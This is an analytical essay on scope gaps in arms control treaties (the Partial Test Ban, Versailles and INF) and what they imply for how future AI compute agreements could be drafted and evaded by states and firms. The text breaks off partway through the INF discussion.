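# Gaps in the Scope of Arms Control Agreements, and What They Imply for AI Treaties

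## What an agreement covers and how it can be circumvented

An arms control agreement is a commitment among states to limit which weapons they build, how many they hold, where they put them or how they use them in war. These agreements range from treaties with inspectors and detailed annexes to unsigned, informal understandings. Researchers and arms control specialists have recently begun to discuss similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI), often centered on the computing power that developers use to make their models.

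An arms control agreement binds certain states, in certain places, with respect to certain weapons or activities, for a certain time. These limits make up its scope. A government or company that wants to keep doing what an agreement restricts can either break it or look for a way to achieve the same end outside its scope. These problems need different remedies, because inspectors cannot stop conduct that the text allows, and better drafting does little against a government that is prepared to cheat.

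### The dimensions of scope

The parties to an agreement are the states that have accepted it. A state that has not joined is a non-party and has no duties under the agreement. The territory is where the duties apply, which may be the parties' own land, a single region, or the whole world, including the high seas and outer space.

Covered items are the weapons, materials or machines that an agreement restricts. Drafters sometimes define them by a measurable threshold, such as missile range in the 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They can also define an item by its purpose. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the international protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness but sets no limit on a laser's power. A threshold is easier to check but also easier to design around,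 since a weapon just outside it is lawful. A purpose test is harder to evade in this way but leads to arguments about what the designers intended.

Covered activities are what the parties may not do with the items an agreement covers. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions forbid development, production and stockpiling. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia let both sides keep building nuclear weapons but capped their numbers. Other agreements restrict only the use of weapons in war.

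Readers most easily overlook a treaty's time dimension, which includes when its duties begin, how long they last, and how much notice a party must give before leaving.

### Four ways round an agreement, and a test

People who want to avoid a restriction without giving up the activity have four main routes:

- Relocation moves a restricted activity or item to a place that the agreement does not cover. Example: a company whose home country caps the size of AI training runs carries out a bigger one in a country with no cap.
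- A proxy is a state, company or armed group that the agreement does not bind and that does what a party may not. Example: a government observes a ceasefire while a militia that it supplies, and that signed nothing, keeps firing.
- Substitution replaces a covered item with an uncovered one that serves the same purpose. Example: the rules before the First World War outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so at Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre call technically allowable.
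- Reclassification gives a covered item or activity a new label and changes little else about it. Example: a state that has promised to stop testing weapons describes its next nuclear explosion as a civil engineering project.

Whether any of these is lawful depends on the treaty's text. Moving an activity abroad, for example, breaches a treaty whose duties apply wherever a party acts, but not one whose duties apply only within the party's territory. The test in each case is whether the conduct would still have happened if every party had complied with the text. If so, it is a scope gap, meaning conduct that defeats the agreement's purpose without breaching its text. Otherwise, it is a violation, whether hidden or open.

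The test has two weaknesses. Parties can disagree in good faith about what a clause means, and so about the test's result. Judging an agreement's purpose also takes care, because negotiators often leave things out deliberately, and an omission that nobody minds is not a gap. The fairest standard is the aim the parties themselves declared.

### A short example: the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 8 megatons and got about 15. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and people living on a nearby atoll. Public alarm pushed the nuclear powers into talks on a test ban from 1955. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history published with the treaty's text, describes eight years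 of argument in which verification was the hardest obstacle to overcome.

Underground nuclear tests caused most of the difficulty in verifying a test ban. In 1958, a conference of experts in Geneva agreed on a control system with 170 to 180 land stations, ten ships, and on-site inspections of tremors that might be either earthquakes or explosions. New data from American underground tests then showed that the recommended methods for telling the two apart worked less well than the experts had believed. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, and the United States would not go below seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from seismology, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes.

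On 2 July 1963 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the seas, but not underground. Both sides already trusted their systems for detecting tests in those three environments, and their ability to verify a ban largely determined what the treaty covered. Negotiators finished it within ten days of starting talks.

Within those limits, the treaty was tightly drafted. It banned "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests, so a party could not evade it by calling a weapon test peaceful. The American official George Ball explained to President Kennedy that, without further controls, nobody could reliably tell the two apart. The ban covered the high seas and any place under a party's "jurisdiction or control", which made it hard to evade by moving tests elsewhere. To prevent testing through proxies, a separate paragraph required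 each party to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a banned explosion anywhere in the world.

Two openings remained: the underground environment, and the states that stayed out. France and China never signed. Adding up the yearly counts in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* gives this picture:

| State | Atmosphere, to 1963 | Atmosphere, from 1964 | Underground, to 1963 | Underground, from 1964 |
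|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (party) | 217 | 0 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union (party) | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
| United Kingdom (party) | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| France (non-party) | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China (non-party) | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |

(The atmospheric columns include a few underwater explosions, and the first American figure includes the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945.)

After the treaty, the three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere and carried out 1,199 tests underground, about twice as many as all their tests before it, though over a longer period. The treaty does not account for all of that shift, since the United States had already held 57 underground tests in 1962, more than it held above ground that year. The Soviet change was much sharper, from two underground tests before the treaty to 494 after it.

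All 1,199 tests could have taken place without any party breaking the treaty. Whether they count as a scope gap depends on the treaty's purpose, and the preamble gives two. The parties wanted to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", and the treaty did well on this among its members. They also sought "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time", and the underground programme was a very large gap relative to that aim. The 69 French and Chinese atmospheric tests were a gap relative to both aims.

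Some underground tests may have violated the treaty, which forbade any explosion that sent radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) records that many underground blasts vented material into the air. Where that material drifted into another country, the party had broken the treaty. The tally also mentions a suspected explosion in 1979, the "Vela incident", which independent experts think was an atmospheric test, probably by Israel with South African help. No government has officially confirmed it. If a party to the treaty was responsible, the test was a concealed violation, and a broader treaty would not have prevented it.

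The underground gap proved hard to close. Any amendment needed the votes of all three original parties. Six countries proposed in 1988 to extend the ban to every environment, and at the resulting conference in January 1991 the United States made clear it would block the change. A separate treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. As of October 2025 it had not entered into force, because nine states whose ratification it requires had not ratified.

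Non-parties can also weaken the resolve of the states inside an agreement. From late 1958 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union observed an informal halt to nuclear testing that France did not share. France tested four times between February 1960 and April 1961, and that May the Soviet government warned that further French tests might compel it to resume. It resumed on 1 September, although France had not tested again since April. The French tests may have been only a pretext, but they still gave the Soviet government a useful excuse.

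### Territory, non-parties and proxies in treaty law

General rules of international law fill in much of what a treaty leaves unstated. The main collection of these rules is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

Under Article 29, a treaty is "binding upon each party in respect of its entire territory" unless the parties intended otherwise. A government therefore cannot quietly exempt a province or an island. The article does not settle whether a party's duties also apply to what it does abroad, so drafters who want them to apply there have to say so in the treaty.

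Treaties usually define the reach of a state's obligations with the phrase "jurisdiction or control". Jurisdiction generally means legal authority, such as a state has over ships flying its flag, and control means actual command, such as a state has over land its army occupies. A 2001 United Nations draft on cross-border harm refers to activities in states' territory "or otherwise under their jurisdiction or control", which treats territory as one case of jurisdiction or control. The reach of an obligation depends just as much on whether the phrase applies to places or to persons and companies. The test ban applies it to places. If a private company from a party state set off an explosion in a non-party's desert, the explosion would not be at a place under the home state's jurisdiction or control, and the home state would be in breach only if it had caused, encouraged or taken part in the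 explosion. A clause that applied to persons and companies under a state's jurisdiction or control would reach further.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. The two exceptions are that a non-party can accept an obligation expressly and in writing (Article 35), and that a treaty rule can become customary law that binds states generally (Article 38). Neither gives the parties a way to force an unwilling state to comply.

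A treaty's purpose offers limited help in filling gaps in its wording. Articles 26 and 31 of the Vienna Convention require parties to perform and interpret treaties in good faith, and to read the terms in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A lawyer might argue that a party is not acting in good faith if it changes a banned activity just enough to fall outside the text. But Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, so purpose helps mainly in choosing between readings that the words allow. No plausible reading of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covers contained underground tests, because its text leaves a ban on those to a later treaty.

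Whether conduct breaches a treaty or falls outside its scope also matters legally. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other side to suspend or terminate it, and parties to multilateral treaties have similar rights. Conduct outside the treaty's scope is not a breach, so these rights do not apply. The aggrieved side can try to renegotiate, or leave if the treaty permits it.

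Proxies also raise the question of whose act it was. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it at the time. The acts of its organs, such as the army or a ministry, always count as its own. Under Article 8, the acts of private persons or groups also count if they are in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

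Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group before the group's conduct counts as the state's. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels it had financed and supplied, but not for everything the contras did. Heavy subsidy and dependence were not enough; the state had to have effective control of the particular operations. In the Tadić case of 1999, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control", meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as funding and equipping it. The International Law Commission observed that the tribunal was judging an individual's criminal guilt rather than state responsibility, and left the degree of control to be weighed case by case.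 Similarly, a state's ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's, but using that ownership to bring about a particular result can.

A state that pays and equips an armed group but stays out of its operations often does not violate a treaty that binds only states' own conduct. The gap is wider when a state helps another state. Articles 16 and 17 of the Articles on State Responsibility make a state responsible for assisting or directing another state's wrongful act, but a state that never joined a treaty commits no wrongful act under it by doing what the treaty bans. Helping that state is therefore lawful unless the treaty forbids the help, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty does by barring parties from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" nuclear tests.

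### What an AI agreement would have to cover

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, as a general-purpose technology that has many civilian uses, is developed mostly by private firms, and is hard to define in a legal text. Partly for this reason, proposals tend to focus on the computing capacity behind the models, or compute, which is more tangible.

Compute comes from specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Analysts often measure it in equivalents of one such chip, Nvidia's H100. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, and the large ones are fairly easy to spot because they need so much power and cooling. But finding a data centre does not reveal who is using it, because customers can rent chips remotely through cloud services. The chips' user, owner and host country may have nothing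 to do with one another. A treaty that covers places binds the host country, but the user's own government may have no duty under it.

The same chips can be used for both training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using large amounts of data. A big training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, and operators can spread it over many sites. An agreement limited to training leaves inference unrestricted, and developers can often get better results from an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Telling the two uses apart requires knowing what happens inside the data centre. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) identifies the closest nuclear parallel as the work of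 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian material within a country stays in civilian use. Verifying limits that rival states have negotiated with each other is a separate task, and the essay criticises AI writers for conflating the two kinds of verification.

Rules on training usually rest on a threshold in FLOP, the count of individual arithmetic operations in a run. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Ten thousand of them, running for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their top speed, perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 × 0.4, or about 10^25 FLOP. Compliance with a threshold can therefore be checked in principle from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. But the amount of computation used in training is only loosely related to what the model can do. As training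 methods improve, a run below the threshold can produce a model as capable as one that once required a run above it.

Daley considers an example agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on listed chips, and undeclared runs above that amount are forbidden. Because the agreement is limited to two parties, listed chips, and training above a threshold, it could miss a run in a third country by a company that neither government directs, a run on unlisted chips, or a run kept just below the threshold. Daley limited the example to two parties to keep the analysis simple, and accepts that a real arrangement would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services and training capacity.

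A trained model is harder to control than the chips used to train it. The model is a file of parameters, known as weights. One trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original intact, and anyone with the copy and enough chips can run the model in any country. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not normally apply to acts completed before it took effect. A ban on large training runs would therefore leave existing models legal to keep, run and send abroad unless it also covered those activities.

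## The Treaty of Versailles: German weapons work moved abroad

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany and the Allies signed in June 1919 after the First World War, cut the German army to 100,000 men and aimed to leave the country without tanks, military aircraft, submarines or poison gas. The German armed forces, the Reichswehr, kept working on all four and did much of that work abroad. Some of it broke the treaty, but some did not, because several of the bans applied only "in Germany".

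### Where the bans applied

Article 171, printed in *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)* of the U.S. State Department's annotated edition of the treaty, states that the manufacture and importation of poison gas "are strictly forbidden in Germany". It also prohibits "the manufacture and the importation into Germany" of tanks and armoured cars. Article 191 covered submarines, and the State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)* prints two versions of it. The draft that the Allies handed over on 7 May 1919 forbade "the construction and acquisition" of any submarine in Germany. The final text kept "in Germany" but changed the wording to "construction or acquisition", so that nobody could argue that the ban covered only doing both.

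Other clauses had no geographic limit. Under Article 198, in the U.S. State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, the armed forces of Germany "must not include any military or naval air forces". Article 190 forbade Germany "to construct or acquire any warships" except for a short list of replacements.

In Article 179, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)*, Germany agreed to send no military, naval or air mission to any foreign country. It also had to take "appropriate measures" to stop its nationals from leaving to join a foreign force, to help train one, or to give military instruction in any foreign country. In return, the Allies promised not to hire German instructors. The Soviet Union, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Turkey had not signed the treaty and had made no such promise.

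### What Germany moved, and where

The Soviet Union was the most important host of German weapons work. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, dates the first Soviet contacts with the German army to 1921 or perhaps 1920. In March 1922 a secret section of the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union. That September General Hans von Seeckt, the army's commander, wrote that the government's participation and even its official knowledge must be "entirely excluded". But the leading ministers of every cabinet in the 1920s knew at least roughly what was going on.

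Burns and Urquidi date the flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, to 1924. It trained pilots from about 1926 until 1933. The German army ran the school and spent about two million marks on it, out of the nearly ten million it budgeted for flying after 1925. The school trained about 120 fighter pilots and nearly 100 observers, whose courses moved to Brunswick, inside Germany, in 1930. It gave Germany experienced airmen for the Luftwaffe, the air force whose existence Hitler's government announced in March 1935, but it did not lead to any particular aircraft.

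The German army also ran Kama, a tank school near Kazan. It trained tank commanders there from 1929 to 1933 and tested prototypes on the school's ranges. In 1928 the army had paid Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall to design and build two light tanks each, and it later ordered a heavier type with a larger gun. Neither type became the standard tank of the next war. Gustav Krupp boasted in 1942 that his firm had worked out the basic principles of tank armament and turret design by 1926, three years before Kama opened. If he was right, Kama mostly contributed trained officers and experience in driving and firing tanks. Krupp delivered its first five production tanks in August 1933 and another hundred in 1934.

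Of the weapons work Germany moved abroad, the work on gas produced the least. A German front company funded a plant near Samara in the early 1920s to make chlorine, phosgene and other gases, but the Soviet side complained that the Germans were holding back information, and the plant closed in 1925. From 1928 into the early 1930s, the German army tested gas weapons outdoors at a site called Tomka on the lower Volga. At home the big chemical firms refused to help, apparently for fear of losing foreign business, and in 1931 army officials were still asking whether to continue. No important weapon came out of Tomka, and Germany's later nerve agents came from insecticide research at a chemical company.

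The link between work done abroad and later German weapons is clearest for submarines. In 1922 Krupp set up a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), staffed it with its own design team from Kiel, and ran it with a subsidy from the German navy. From The Hague, IvS sold submarine designs to foreign navies, including those of Finland and Turkey, and retired German officers helped with construction. The German navy also used IvS to order a 250-ton boat from a Finnish yard at Turku, which became the prototype for U-1 to U-24. A 750-ton boat built at Cadiz in Spain became the model for U-25 and U-26. Finland bought the first boat in 1936, and Turkey later bought the second. When Britain agreed in June 1935 that Germany could have submarines again, Germany already had designs it had tested at sea, and U-1 entered service eleven days later.

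Krupp also controlled Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, from 1925 to 1935. In these years Krupp designed and tested at least eight new artillery pieces, including a self-propelled gun, working partly at Bofors and partly in Berlin and Essen. Historians usually trace the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, one of the best-known German weapons of the Second World War, to the Krupp engineers who worked in Sweden.

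The work abroad did not give Germany an arsenal in the 1920s. In February 1927 General Wilhelm Heye told the cabinet that the army had no tanks, pilots, heavy artillery or gas weapons, and the navy's chief reported that he had no aircraft or submarines. Heye was making a case for more money or at least more latitude, and Lipetsk was already training pilots, so he may have exaggerated. But by one estimate Germany had only 70 military aircraft in 1931. The work abroad preserved skills and designs, and Germany built weapons in large numbers only after Hitler took power and rebuilt the forces at home.

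### What the text allowed and what it forbade

All five relocations worked against the purpose of disarming Germany. Whether they were scope gaps or violations differs within each project as well as between them:

| Relocation | Outside the text | Against the text |
|---|---|---|
| Lipetsk | A school on foreign soil (Article 176 limited only military schools in Germany) | An air arm within the German forces (198); sending instructors (179) |
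| Kama | A school on foreign soil | Building tanks in Germany (171) and exporting them (170); sending instructors (179) |
| Tomka | Testing gas on foreign soil | Any gas or equipment made in Germany and exported for the tests (170); sending instructors (179) |
| IvS | Designing and building submarines abroad for foreign navies | Any submarine that Germany itself built or acquired (190) |
| Bofors | Krupp's design and manufacture in Sweden | The related design work at unapproved sites in Germany (168) |

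The German flying school at Lipetsk violated the treaty. Personnel lists make it hard to accept the possible defence that a flying school is not an air force and that officers who had formally retired were not part of the German forces. An agreement of May 1926 allowed no more than 36 members of the German army and navy to hold pilot's licences, but in November 1930 the army listed 167 flying officers on active service. Some may have been observers without a licence, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

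Article 179 covered Germans who left to give military instruction "in any foreign country" and did not specify whom they taught. It therefore applied to the instructors at Lipetsk and Kama even when all their pupils were German, and the German government could not claim to be preventing them from going when it was sending them. The article did not forbid Germans to receive instruction abroad, so it left the pupils free to go.

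IvS and Bofors are the difficult cases. Burns and Urquidi conclude that making forbidden weapons abroad through private firms, even with military subsidies, appears to have been a "legal" way round the treaty, and German officials always took the same position. For submarines, the obstacle to this argument is Article 190, which bound Germany everywhere, so their legality depends on whether the boats counted as Germany's own work. Under the modern rules on state responsibility, the navy's subsidy alone would not make them Germany's work, and the boats that Finland ordered for itself had a real foreign customer. The case for a violation is much stronger for the two prototypes, because the German navy ordered the 250-ton boat at Turku through IvS and seems to have directed the building of the Cadiz boat.

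If the treaty had banned Germany from building submarines anywhere, or from causing or helping anyone else to do so, it would have covered IvS without any argument about who controlled the company. The 1963 test ban used similar wording.

### Why the inspectors could not follow

The Allies set up three control commissions, for the army, the navy and the air force. According to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, they could go as often as they liked to "any point whatever in German territory", but they had no right to inspect sites elsewhere. Inspecting Lipetsk would have required the consent of the Soviet government, which had no duty to agree and good reason to refuse.

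The Allied control commissions were also limited in which clauses they could enforce. Article 203 put them in charge only of clauses with a time limit, such as the surrender of surplus guns by a certain date. About half the conditions in the treaty's military part had no time limit, including Article 170 on exports, Article 171 on tanks and gas, and Article 179 on Germans abroad. The clauses that mattered most for moving weapons work abroad were therefore, in theory, the responsibility of some other body, but the Allies never quite settled which one. The League of Nations was supposed to take over eventually, but no government asked it to inspect Germany, and it never did.

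The timing of the Allied commissions' closures made this worse. The air commission closed in March 1922, before Lipetsk existed, although a smaller committee stayed until August 1926. The naval commission closed in September 1924, and the military one on 31 January 1927, before either Tomka or Kama had opened. By then the Allies knew something of the German-Soviet work, which had become public in 1926. They still withdrew the military commission, while a dispute about German fortifications in the east was unresolved.

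The host countries had their own reasons to take part. The Soviet Union got German money, a look at German equipment and methods, and places for its officers on the courses at Kama. The quarrel over the Samara plant shows how much it valued the technical information. Finland and Turkey got modern submarines, Dutch and Spanish yards got orders, and Bofors got Krupp's engineers and capital. None of these states was breaking a promise, and stopping them would have meant offering them something better or pressuring them one by one.

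### Would China treat an AI agreement as Germany treated Versailles?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours international limits on AI for two reasons. First, it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. Second, they say, it intends to cheat. American courts and agencies would hold American companies to the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed them. They call this "the same dynamic" as Germany's implementation of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. They add that other governments knew of the German violations but lacked the political will to punish them. They conclude that the United States should unilaterally deny China chips and other inputs.

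The comparison with an AI treaty is weakest on motive, because Versailles was imposed on a defeated state. The web edition *Primary Documents* records that Germany had three weeks to accept terms it had not seen before, and that the Allies ignored most of its objections. The German delegation had offered to accept any limits on aviation that applied to all members of the League, and it asked for talks on armaments. The treaty disarmed Germany while its neighbours kept large armies. In 1929 France had over 350,000 men in Europe, and Poland had over 250,000. German officers thought evasion was honourable, as Admiral Erich Raeder, the former head of the navy, told the Nuremberg tribunal after the Second World War. China would sign an AI treaty only if it preferred the treaty to having none, and the same limits would presumably bind the United States. China would therefore have less reason for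 resentment, and it would lose something if the agreement collapsed.

Even if China signed a treaty willingly, it might not comply. Dodge and Hochberg's other example of cheating, the Soviet Union, negotiated its agreements as an equal. Their strongest point, about unequal enforcement at home, does not depend on how a treaty came about, but Germany is an awkward example of it. In the 1920s Germany was a parliamentary republic with courts, and it passed laws to carry out the treaty, including one in December 1920 on the import and export of war material. The army evaded these laws with ministers' partial knowledge, so a legal system does not guarantee compliance when the military cheats.

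They also generalize too much about consequences. The Allies were due to leave the northern Rhineland in January 1925 but stayed for another year, citing German failures to disarm. During that year Krupp began demolishing its large gunmaking plants and Germany settled a long list of Allied complaints. Pressure worked while the Allies occupied territory that Germany wanted back, but it had little effect on the work in the Soviet Union and weakened after the Allies left. By 1933 Britain's evidence of violations came from secret sources that it could not use in public, and no official body existed to establish the facts openly.

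Germany cheated on the treaty, but even if it had kept every clause, a German-owned company in The Hague could have gone on designing submarines for foreign navies and keeping German engineers in practice. Stricter enforcement would not have stopped that work. Similarly, a Chinese or American company could train an AI model in a third country under a treaty that covered only the parties' territory. Negotiation may not close this gap either. The Allies in 1919 could write nearly any text they liked, and they still left German firms free to build submarines abroad for other navies. Governments bargaining as equals would each have a say in the wording, and each might want to keep some freedom for itself.

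## The INF Treaty: missiles and states left outside a two-party ban

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. They negotiated it as equals, and each kept some freedom that it did not want to give up. It was the first treaty between them to eliminate a whole class of missiles that both had deployed. It ended in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of secretly violating it and complained that China, which had never joined, could build the same missiles without limit.

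### What the two parties banned

A ballistic missile coasts along an arc after its engines burn out, while a cruise missile flies on wings like a pilotless aircraft. The treaty text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), covers both kinds if they are ground-launched and have a range of 500 to 5,500 km, whether their warheads are nuclear or conventional. Each party had to destroy all such missiles and their launchers within three years, and could not possess, produce or flight-test them afterwards. The ban had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk.

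The ban also applied worldwide, which took nearly six years to agree. The main Soviet missile, the SS-20, was mobile and could carry three warheads about 4,000 km. President Reagan proposed a worldwide ban in November 1981, but the Soviet side wanted limits only for Europe. As late as October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to clear Europe of the missiles but keep 33 SS-20s in Asia. The Soviet Union had 162 of them east of the Urals, chiefly to threaten China, and could have moved any that remained there back west in a crisis. Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban in June 1987. Neither party could then get around the ban by relocation, as Germany had done under the Treaty of Versailles.

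According to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 paper *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, while inspectors from each side watched. Inspectors could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and ten a year by the end, and permanently monitor the gates of one missile plant in the other country, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna, Utah, in the United States. But they could go only to sites that the parties had listed, and their inspection rights expired after 13 years, in May 2001. After that, each government had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence to check a ban that was meant to be permanent.

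### Substitutes at sea, in the air and above 5,500 km

The treaty deliberately left out missiles fired from ships, submarines and aircraft, whatever their range. Early in the talks the Soviet Union proposed limits that would have covered American aircraft based in Europe and American sea-launched cruise missiles, and the United States refused. Both countries later used the exemption heavily. In October 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr cruise missiles more than 1,500 km at targets in Syria, which the treaty allowed because the missiles were launched from ships.

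Long-range missiles could also substitute for the banned ones. In 1988 the US defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, told senators that the Soviet Union could retarget its intercontinental missiles on Europe "with some disruption to their programming", and that the United States could do the same.

Sea-launched and intercontinental missiles are imperfect substitutes for the missiles the treaty banned. Ships are expensive and few, and a government that uses intercontinental missiles on regional targets has fewer left for its main opponent. Truck-mounted cruise missiles are cheap and easy to hide. To the treaty's credit, the parties gave up weapons of real military value in 1987, but that value also gave them a reason to want the weapons back.

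The upper threshold also had a weakness, because the treaty counted a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test. A single flight beyond 5,500 km therefore made it an intercontinental missile, outside the ban, even if every later test was much shorter. Senators noticed this during ratification, and Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, agreed that the text allowed it. The State Department later said that a missile tested at long range in one configuration and at shorter range in another might count as two types, but it did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed.

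Russia did something close to this with the RS-26. In May 2012 the missile flew about 5,800 km, only 300 km past the limit. In October 2012 and June 2013 it flew about 2,050 km, reportedly with a different payload on the last flight. Critics accused Russia of designing a missile for European targets and giving it one long flight to take it outside the treaty. Russia may also have had an innocent reason for the short flights, since they ended at the test range for its missile defence radars. The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation. On the public evidence, Russia at most exploited a gap in the treaty's scope, much as chip designers later redesigned processors to fall just below an export-control threshold.

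### Missiles in allied hands

The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, which left out any that its allies owned. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* describes an early Soviet proposal to count British and French nuclear forces toward the Western total. The United States refused to bargain over other countries' weapons, and the Soviet Union eventually dropped the demand.

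West Germany's 72 Pershing Ia missiles were harder to ignore. They had a range of roughly 740 km, and the United States held their nuclear warheads. The treaty listed the Pershing Ia by name, but only as an American type. Soviet negotiators wanted the German missiles included, and the United States answered that a two-party treaty could not cover them. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the argument in August 1987 by announcing that West Germany would scrap its Pershings once the two powers had eliminated their own missiles, which it did.

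Kohl's pledge was outside the treaty, which gave Soviet inspectors no right to check it. The pledge worked because West Germany had little use for the missiles without American warheads, and because everyone knew the missiles existed.

The West did not know about the equivalent missiles in Eastern Europe, which were SS-23s, mobile Soviet ballistic missiles that the treaty also listed by name. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had some, and it emerged that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria did too. The Soviet government said that it had handed the missiles over before the treaty was signed, with conventional warheads only. American officials complained of bad faith.

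Whether the transfers broke the treaty depends on when they happened and who controlled the missiles afterward. The two parties had to declare, and then destroy, every missile they possessed as of 1 November 1987. If the Soviet Union had given up control of the SS-23s by then, it no longer possessed them and the treaty did not cover them. If the transfers came later, or if Soviet troops kept control, the Soviet Union was hiding missiles it had promised to destroy. The treaty did not explicitly ban transfers, and Article XIV only barred the parties from taking on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty. The ban on production did prevent either party from making new missiles for an ally, so the gap was limited to existing missiles.

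Inspections would not have found the SS-23s because inspectors could visit listed Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but not the bases of those countries' own armies. The missiles became known because East Germany's communist government had fallen. Germany destroyed its share in the 1990s, Slovakia finished destroying its missiles in 2000, and Bulgaria destroyed the last ones in 2002 with American money.

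A similar problem could arise with AI models. A government that expected a ban on keeping certain models could send copies to an ally, delete its own just before the ban took effect, and then truthfully declare that it had none. An agreement could deal with this by requiring parties to declare past transfers as well as current holdings, and to recover or destroy what they had sent.

### China outside the treaty

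China had a small force of missiles in the banned range in 1987, and neither party tried to bring it into the talks. China then built the largest such force in the world. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who led American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the INF Treaty if China were a member. The US Defense Department's 2024 report on the Chinese military estimated that China had about 1,300 ballistic missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 3,000 km, 500 with ranges of 3,000 to 5,500 km, and 400 ground-launched cruise missiles. The total of 2,200 is not far short of the 2,692 missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union together had destroyed, and it excludes some 900 shorter-range missiles, many of which can also fly more than 500 km.

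China broke no promise by building them. Nor was it acting for either party, so rules against proxies would not have helped.

Russia complained about the countries left outside the treaty before the United States did. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Later a deputy minister, Anatoly Antonov, said that almost 30 countries had missiles in the banned range, most of them close to Russia. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* reports the same complaint from Russian critics, who pointed out that other countries' nuclear missiles of this range could reach Russia but not the United States. The critics also resented the loss of the SS-23, which Gorbachev had agreed to ban although its operational range was below 500 km.

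In 2007 Russia proposed at the United Nations that the treaty be opened to every state with the kind of missiles it banned. The United States backed the proposal in a joint statement with Russia, but no other state took it up.

China had little reason to accept the proposal. It relied mainly on ground-launched missiles to threaten American bases and ships in the western Pacific, while the United States could threaten China from ships and aircraft that the treaty did not cover. A ban on the same terms would have eliminated most of China's missile force but required no cuts from the United States, which had already given up its own missiles of this type. The two parties offered China nothing in exchange, such as limits on American sea-launched missiles, and may not have expected the proposal to succeed.

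### The 9M729 and the clause on test launchers

The dispute that ended the treaty was about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, and it turned on a clause that the exemption for ships and aircraft had made necessary. Engineers often test a naval missile from land first, because it is cheaper and easier to measure. Under Article VII, paragraph 11, a cruise missile fired from land did not count as ground-launched if it met these conditions:

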